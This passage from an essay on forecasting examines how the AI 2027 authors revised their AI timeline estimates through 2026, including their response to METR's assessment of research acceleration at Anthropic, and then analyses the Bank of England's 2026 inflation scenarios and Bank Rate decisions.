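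The confusion over the title caused trouble in January 2026, after the group had pushed its dates later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", which compares an old mode with a new median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several newspapers that made the same comparison, and admits that the group hadn't shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The median had moved by about two years. A title that gave the date of the edition instead of the date of the outcome would have prevented some of the confusion.

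### Later, then earlier

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions since publication. The table shows the two main authors' medians for AI that can take over programming. From January 2026 they used a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

| Edition | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
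|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | early 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The move to later dates began within weeks. In May 2025 Lifland changed his two models after criticism, and their medians moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. By the end of the year the group had built a new model and thought progress was a little slower than in the story.

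The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed most of this in April. Its main evidence was the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The same model was among the new data behind the faster doubling time, so he may have counted some of its success twice. But his impression may also add some separate evidence, because using a model at work can reveal things that a benchmark misses.

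In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, one extrapolating company revenue and the other "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and supposed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder would need an uplift of about 20, so the excess must grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic implied, the date would be late 2027. The uncertainty is still very wide, with Lifland's 10th percentile at June 2027 and his 90th at October 2070.

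Kokotajlo was struck that the two new methods and the old one gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he had taken the sensible precaution of guessing the inputs without working out the results. But he guessed all the inputs himself, and all three methods feed the same model of how AI research speeds up, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters would be. From August, the dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some of the earlier dates did not, so a small part of the move to earlier dates may come from this change of definition.

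Over sixteen months, both authors moved their forecasts about two years later and then back to roughly where they had started. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* says they drifted towards its own, more cautious position in 2025 and then "snapped back". FutureSearch's forecast moved from 2032 to 2031. Overreaction could produce this pattern, but so could honest updating if progress slowed and then sped up, and one instance isn't enough to show which.

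Kokotajlo and Lifland have also published their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every mental task, and this longer record is easier to interpret. Kokotajlo revised his median four times, always to an earlier date, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022. Lifland revised his five times, also always earlier, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The oldest figures are reconstructed from other forecasts, and the rule that revisions should average zero holds exactly for probabilities and means, not for medians. Even so, moves of a decade or more in the same direction suggest that both men were slow to take in new information.

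Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. But the same surprise caught all three groups that expected slower progress, so their errors together are only slightly stronger evidence than one group's error would be.

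Lifland and Kokotajlo also revise by scoring their scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent, and in August to between 70 and 90 per cent. This is a good use of a detailed scenario, because people can score it long before its main event is due. The result depends on how one averages, though. In February, counting each prediction separately instead of grouping them gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

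### The revision of November 2026

The newest revision is the largest. On 5 November, the evaluators at METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

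Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In August this speed-up had been one of the measures furthest behind the story. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

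This was unlikely under their August model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Their position was like that of the engineer whose permits have risen eightfold, though less extreme. They could reweight what they had or look for what was wrong with it, and they did both.

They reweighted by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which is a crude way to apply Bayes' rule. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. But the remaining futures are unusual, and if the model is wrong in some way that nobody has varied, they match the speed-up by accident and are a poor guide to what comes next. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the remaining futures. Simple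 extrapolations that don't depend on the full model gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The broad conclusion therefore doesn't rest on the filtering alone, although most of the methods draw on the same evidence from Anthropic.

They then listed possible faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion about which was responsible. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. That is reasonable for a warning, but as a result this edition revises the probabilities of cases that still need to be redrawn.

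They should be less surprised if the speed-up was near the bottom of METR's range, because a speed-up of that size would have been much less improbable in August. Outsiders can't easily judge where in the range it was, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but then decided that people were updating too quickly (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic, Tadepalli argues, has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments. If that power grew at twice its usual rate, it would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, so AI would account for less of the speed-up. Tadepalli also questions informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli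 calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models, and doubts that the staff would agree. From a survey at OpenAI, Tadepalli derives a factor of only about 1.3. The argument about computing power is strong. The OpenAI comparison is weaker, because the survey asked researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of an older model, which leaves out what the older model already contributed.

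Tadepalli also points out that faster AI research at one company is evidence about the automation of research, not about whether AI will then outdo people at everything else. Similarly, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the report strongly supports the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderately supports the separate claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Bayes' rule requires this separation because the same news can be strong evidence for one hypothesis and weak evidence for another.

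Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and counts Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field as evidence against the idea that stronger internal models now decide the race. If forecasters respond more to alarming news than to reassuring news, their later revisions should tend towards later dates, and readers can check this in the next few editions. The main forecast will be harder to check, because whether a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones depends on its private preferences, and in November the company chose what outsiders could see.

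## A worked case: the Bank of England's inflation outlook in 2026

The Bank of England's main tool for meeting its 2 per cent inflation target is an interest rate called Bank Rate. The Bank publishes a forecast every quarter, and each dated edition is called a vintage. In 2026 a war in the Middle East raised energy prices between the first vintage and the second, and the Bank redrew its cases in every vintage after that.

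| | February | April | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest inflation figure | 3.4% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Oil price per barrel (three-week average) | $64 | $100 | $78 | $108 |
| Central projection | about 2% from spring | none | peak of 3.2% | peak of about 5% |
| Bank Rate decision | hold at 3.75% | hold at 3.75% | hold at 3.75% | raise to 4% |
| Vote | 5–4 | 8–1 | 6–3 | 8–1 |

### February: nearly back to target

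In February the Bank of England expected inflation to fall from 3.4 per cent in December to an average of 2.1 per cent in the second quarter, and to be around the target from April. Much of this looked safe because the government had announced a cut in household energy bills, gas had become cheaper, and the previous year's unusually large rises in water bills and vehicle tax were adding less to inflation.

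Four of the nine committee members wanted to cut Bank Rate at once, and the Bank said that further cuts were likely. The two main risks it named were that wages and prices might keep rising too fast after years of high inflation, and that weak demand might push inflation below the target. A new energy shock was not among them. The Star's *Bank of England risks job market to tame inflation* (2026) took the Bank to be confident about inflation and worried instead about a jobs crisis, since the same forecast had unemployment reaching 5.3 per cent by spring.

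### April: three scenarios and no central case

The US-Israeli war on Iran disrupted oil and gas supplies from the Middle East, and oil reached $119 a barrel on 31 March. In April the Bank of England published three scenarios and called none of them central, noting how hard it had been to forecast inflation during large cost shocks. According to Taylor, the only recent precedent was in May 2020, when the Bank replaced its forecast with a single pandemic scenario. Readers could treat that scenario as central because it was the only one.

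The scenarios differed mainly in energy prices and second-round effects. Higher energy prices raise inflation directly, through petrol and heating bills, and indirectly, as firms pass on their own energy costs. Second-round effects come later, if workers win higher pay to make up for higher prices, or if firms raise prices by more than their costs have risen. These effects worry the Bank most because they can keep inflation high after energy prices stop rising.

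| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil per barrel, peak and end | $108, $72 | $108, $81 | $130, $92 |
| Gas per therm, peak and end | 114p, about 60p | 114p, 86p | 211p, 104p |
| Second-round effects | none | modest | strong |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in spring 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In A, energy prices follow the futures markets, where traders agree prices for later delivery. In B, they follow the same path for six months and then fall more slowly. In all three cases, Bank Rate follows the path financial markets expected, which peaked at 4.2 per cent. The Bank estimated that, in C, one of its policy rules would take Bank Rate to about 5.25 per cent by early 2027.

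The committee held the rate at 3.75 per cent. It argued that a rise would come too late to stop inflation climbing that year, that a weak labour market would limit second-round effects, and that borrowing costs had already gone up. One member voted to raise the rate.

### How extreme was scenario C?

Bank staff set C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options, according to Taylor. An option to buy oil at $150 pays out only if the price rises above $150, so the prices of many such options indicate the odds that traders put on each outcome. These odds may overstate the chance of a spike, because some buyers pay extra for insurance against one. Even so, they provide a measure of how far C is from the centre, which many worst cases lack.

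The 95th percentile applies to energy prices, not to inflation of 6.2 per cent. C also has strong second-round effects. If these mattered as much as energy prices, were equally extreme and were independent of them, the combination would be at about the 99th percentile, by the same arithmetic as for the town's three districts. If they always came with an energy shock of that size, the combination would stay at the 95th. The Bank thinks bigger energy shocks make second-round effects stronger, so the combination is probably somewhere between the 95th and 99th percentiles.

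Scenario C was also the one that made the news. Kelso (2026) opened *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead* with inflation of 6.2 per cent if oil stayed above $130, and only then explained that this was not a forecast. But in Scenario C, oil peaks at $130 and then declines.

Inflation was then lower than in any of the three scenarios. Average inflation for the second quarter was 3.1 per cent in scenarios A and B and 3.6 per cent in C, but actual inflation was 2.8 per cent in April and 2.6 per cent in June. Oil became cheaper around the time of a ceasefire in June, but price rises also slowed across many goods and services, especially food. The Bank had varied energy prices and second-round effects between the scenarios, so a surprise in food prices could take inflation outside all three.

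### Taylor's grid

The Bank moved both drivers in the same direction from A to B to C. Inflation in spring 2027, for example, is 3.2 per cent in B and 5.6 per cent in C. Petrol and household energy directly account for 1.2 percentage points of the 2.4-point difference. The rest comes from firms' higher costs, more expensive imports and second-round effects, and a reader can't tell from the headline figures alone how much each contributes.

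Taylor separated the two drivers by placing the scenarios on a three-by-three grid:

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Central judgement | Stronger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the futures markets | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Rise much further | | | C |

T is the traditional baseline that the Bank didn't publish. M, which comes from a speech by Taylor's colleague Megan Greene, combines B's energy prices with stronger second-round effects. Taylor then plotted all nine combinations, including the four without names.

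In the first year, the nine paths differ mainly because of energy prices. The strength of second-round effects makes little difference until the second and third years. So low inflation in the summer of 2026 was good news about energy and food, but it was almost no evidence of whether second-round effects were coming.

Taylor concedes that the diagonal may be "an inevitability", because a large enough energy shock could itself trigger strong second-round effects. In that case some of the other combinations are unlikely, and publishing all nine would only confuse people. M still seems the most useful addition, because in it inflation becomes a more lasting problem without energy prices rising any further than in B. A planner who watched only the oil price would miss that.

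### July: a central projection again

By July inflation had fallen to 2.6 per cent, and the Bank of England had returned to a central projection with one scenario on each side.

| | Milder | Central | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, compared with central | 3% lower | – | 30% higher |
| Gas, compared with central | 6% lower | – | 60% higher |
| Second-round effects | none | moderate | strong |
| Peak inflation | 3.0% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

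The Bank based the milder scenario on futures prices from early July, when a US–Iranian agreement had calmed the markets. The agreement collapsed before the Bank finished its forecast, so the scenario shows what might have happened if the agreement had held. Inflation peaks only 0.2 points lower in this scenario than in the central projection. June's inflation figure had missed the Bank's April projection by twice that, 0.4 points, so the milder scenario gave planners little that the central projection didn't.

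The adverse scenario is much further from the central case because the Bank thought strong inflation was a bigger risk than weak inflation. But energy prices in the adverse scenario are lower than in scenario C. The Bank said outcomes like C were still possible, though less likely. It used scenario synthesis to help choose the set of scenarios.

The Bank also published a fan chart around the central projection, designed to contain the outcome 90 times in 100. It based the fan's width on its forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic. It no longer tilts the fan to show which way it thinks the risks lean, so readers could learn only from the text that the risks were mostly upward.

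Drawing it this way keeps the committee's judgement out of the statistics, and Taylor criticises the older charts for mixing the two. But the fan can't show how likely the adverse scenario is. The calculation also combines errors from calm years with those from the energy shock of 2022, so the fan is probably too wide for quiet times and too narrow for a year like 2026.

Six members voted to hold and three to raise the rate to 4 per cent. Staff had calculated that preparing for high inflation that never comes can do less harm than doing too little about high inflation that does. The town compared false alarms and misses in the same way, and the comparison supports the case for raising the rate. The majority saw few signs of second-round effects and thought the current rate was already holding inflation down.

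### The July signposts

The July report listed indicators for detecting second-round effects. Some describe conditions at the start, such as how many workers are looking for jobs and how often people search online for news of inflation. Others track how firms set prices and wages.

The first readings were mostly reassuring. Firms expected to raise their own prices by 3.9 per cent over the next year, up from 3.5 per cent before the war. That rise of 0.4 points compares with 1.2 points in the early months of the larger 2022 shock. Only 4 per cent of firms thought the war would increase their profit margins, while about two-thirds expected higher energy prices to reduce them. Firms also expected wage growth to slow from 4 to 3.4 per cent. However, people were searching for news of inflation far more than usual.

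These are sensible things to watch, but the Bank didn't attach a trigger to any of them. It may have been right not to, because several are noisy and traders would bet on any published threshold. But outsiders couldn't tell what reading would lead to a rate rise.

The more serious difficulty is lead time. Most firms settle pay by the second quarter of the year, so the effect on wages may not show until the spring of 2027. Many studies find that a change in interest rates has its greatest effect on inflation after 18 to 24 months, although some recent British estimates are closer to 12. If the committee waited for clear evidence from wages, its decision would therefore have its greatest effect on inflation in 2028 or 2029. The Bank said in July that it might have to change rates before the evidence was clear, and it did so in November.

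| | July report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Private-sector pay growth | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Services inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Economic growth expected for the third quarter | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Oil price per barrel | $78 | $108 |

The wage and services figures had hardly changed. The committee acted because energy prices had risen and the economy was stronger than it had expected, which made second-round effects more likely. So oil and gas prices were the more useful signpost in practice. They update daily and move before wages do.

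### November: inflation of about 5 per cent

Inflation was 3.1 per cent in August and 3.5 per cent in September, 0.4 points above July's projection. The committee held Bank Rate in September but warned that the risks had shifted further upward. By late October, gas futures were about 65 per cent higher than in July. In November the Bank of England projected that inflation would average 4.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2027 and return to 2 per cent in the third quarter of 2028. Eight members voted to raise Bank Rate to 4 per cent, and the ninth wanted 4.25 per cent.

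The Bank kept the format of a central projection and two scenarios but changed their contents.

| | Weaker demand | Central | Adverse inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | as in central | futures markets | oil about 30% higher, gas just over 50% higher |
| Second-round effects | none | fairly strong | stronger |
| Inflation at end of 2027 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Inflation at end of 2028 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
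| Inflation at end of 2029 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

This set covers a wider range than July's. The weaker-demand scenario is also easier to interpret than July's milder one, because it uses the same energy prices as the central projection. Its lower inflation must come from weaker spending and the absence of second-round effects.

The Bank also calculated the interest rates that two simple policy rules would imply in each case. Rates rise over the coming quarters under both rules in all three cases, even with weak demand, and the cases diverge more later. A quarter-point rise was therefore a robust first step in the same sense as the town's reserved site. This supports the decision only modestly, because the rules are illustrative and assume that the committee knows which scenario will happen.

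### What the Bank could have foreseen

In fourteen weeks the inflation peak in the Bank's central view had risen from 3.2 per cent to about 5 per cent. That is above the 4.5 per cent peak of July's adverse scenario but below the 6.2 per cent peak of April's scenario C. These figures support a limited criticism of the July range, but they don't show that it was far too narrow.

Most of the change came from a rise in energy prices after July. The Bank raised its inflation projection for the end of 2026 from 3.2 to 3.8 per cent. Petrol and household energy directly added 0.7 points, more than the whole 0.6-point revision. The Bank raised its projection for the end of 2027 from 2.1 to 4.0 per cent, but the direct effect explains only 0.4 of those 1.9 points. The Bank attributes most of the remainder to slower effects of the same energy prices, such as higher costs for firms and larger second-round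 effects.

February's error has a similar explanation. Inflation in April was 0.8 percentage points above the February forecast, and Taylor attributes almost all of the gap to energy. The Bank couldn't have forecast the war, but after 2022 it should have included an energy shock among its main risks, whether or not anyone expected one soon.

By July the risk of higher energy prices was clear, because oil had already reached $119 that year and the truce had broken down. The Bank's adverse scenario allowed for dearer energy, and it has held up fairly well as a conditional projection. It assumed gas prices about 60 per cent above the July futures prices, and within three months, by late October, futures prices had risen slightly more than that. With gas at about that level, the Bank's central projection for inflation peaked at 4.9 per cent, fairly close to the scenario's 4.5 per cent.

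One reason this could happen so quickly is that in both July and November the Bank set its adverse energy prices as a percentage above futures prices. When oil prices fell between April and July, the adverse case became milder too, although the war hadn't ended. A planner can avoid this by keeping one case at a fixed level of severity until there is a good reason to drop it. Scenario C would have been suitable for this. At its peak, C's gas price is 85 per cent higher than A's, and by late October gas futures were more than 60 per cent above their April level, most of the way to prices that traders in April had thought very unlikely.

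None of this proves that July's range was badly calibrated. The Bank didn't give the adverse scenario a percentile, so nobody can say how often outcomes should be worse than it.

The November projection is also worse than July's adverse scenario only at the peak. In the third quarter of 2028, inflation is 2.8 per cent in the adverse scenario but back to 2 per cent in November's central projection. This is partly because second-round effects are weaker in the November projection, and partly because markets had raised their expectation for Bank Rate at the end of 2027 from 4.2 per cent in July to 4.9 per cent by November. Higher rates bring inflation down faster. Businesses worried about a brief spike therefore had much more reason to feel misled by July's range than those worried about lasting inflation.

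### What the scenarios left out

Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions* reports a different criticism, aimed at the April scenarios. In 2025 the Bank had published estimates of how much a given rise in energy prices affects inflation and growth. Applying these estimates to scenario B's energy prices gives noticeably higher inflation than the Bank showed. The critic also found it odd that growth barely differed between B and C, even though oil was much more expensive in C.

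The complaint about growth is partly right. At its lowest, annual growth is 0.6 per cent in B and 0.3 per cent in C, a small gap for such different energy shocks. The complaint about inflation is harder to judge. Inflation was soon below B rather than above it, but mainly because of food and other prices that have little to do with the critic's point. Energy prices then departed from B's path, so the complaint can never be properly tested.

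Growth was stronger than in any of the Bank's July cases. The Bank had expected 0.3 per cent in the second quarter and 0.1 per cent in the third. The second-quarter figure was 0.5 per cent, and by November the Bank expected 0.7 per cent for the third. Unemployment, which worried commentators in February, was heading for 4.8 per cent at the end of the year. Demand was weaker in both of the Bank's July scenarios than in its central projection. The Bank had no case with strong demand, although strong demand was one of its reasons for raising the rate in November.

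The November set has the same gap. It also has no scenario in which energy prices fall faster than the markets expect, although the Bank says that a lasting peace could cause this, and oil had dropped quickly after the June ceasefire. A haulage firm deciding whether to fix its fuel price for two years would want that scenario as much as the adverse one, because a fall in prices could leave it stuck with an expensive contract.

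### What 2027 can settle

The projection of about 5 per cent inflation in 2027 depends on energy prices and interest rates following market paths, which changed greatly between July and November. The October budget also affects inflation, lowering it by about a quarter of a point in the second quarter of 2027 and raising it by the same amount a year later.

Even the 2027 figures may not show which scenario was closest. At the end of that year, inflation is 4.0 per cent in the central projection and 3.6 per cent with weaker demand. That 0.4-point gap is no larger than the Bank's errors for June and September 2026, on forecasts made only a few months earlier. By the end of 2028 the same two cases are 0.8 points apart, so it will probably take until then to learn whether the second-round effects that the committee acted against were coming. Even then, if inflation is low, it will be hard to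 tell whether the danger was never there or higher interest rates averted it.
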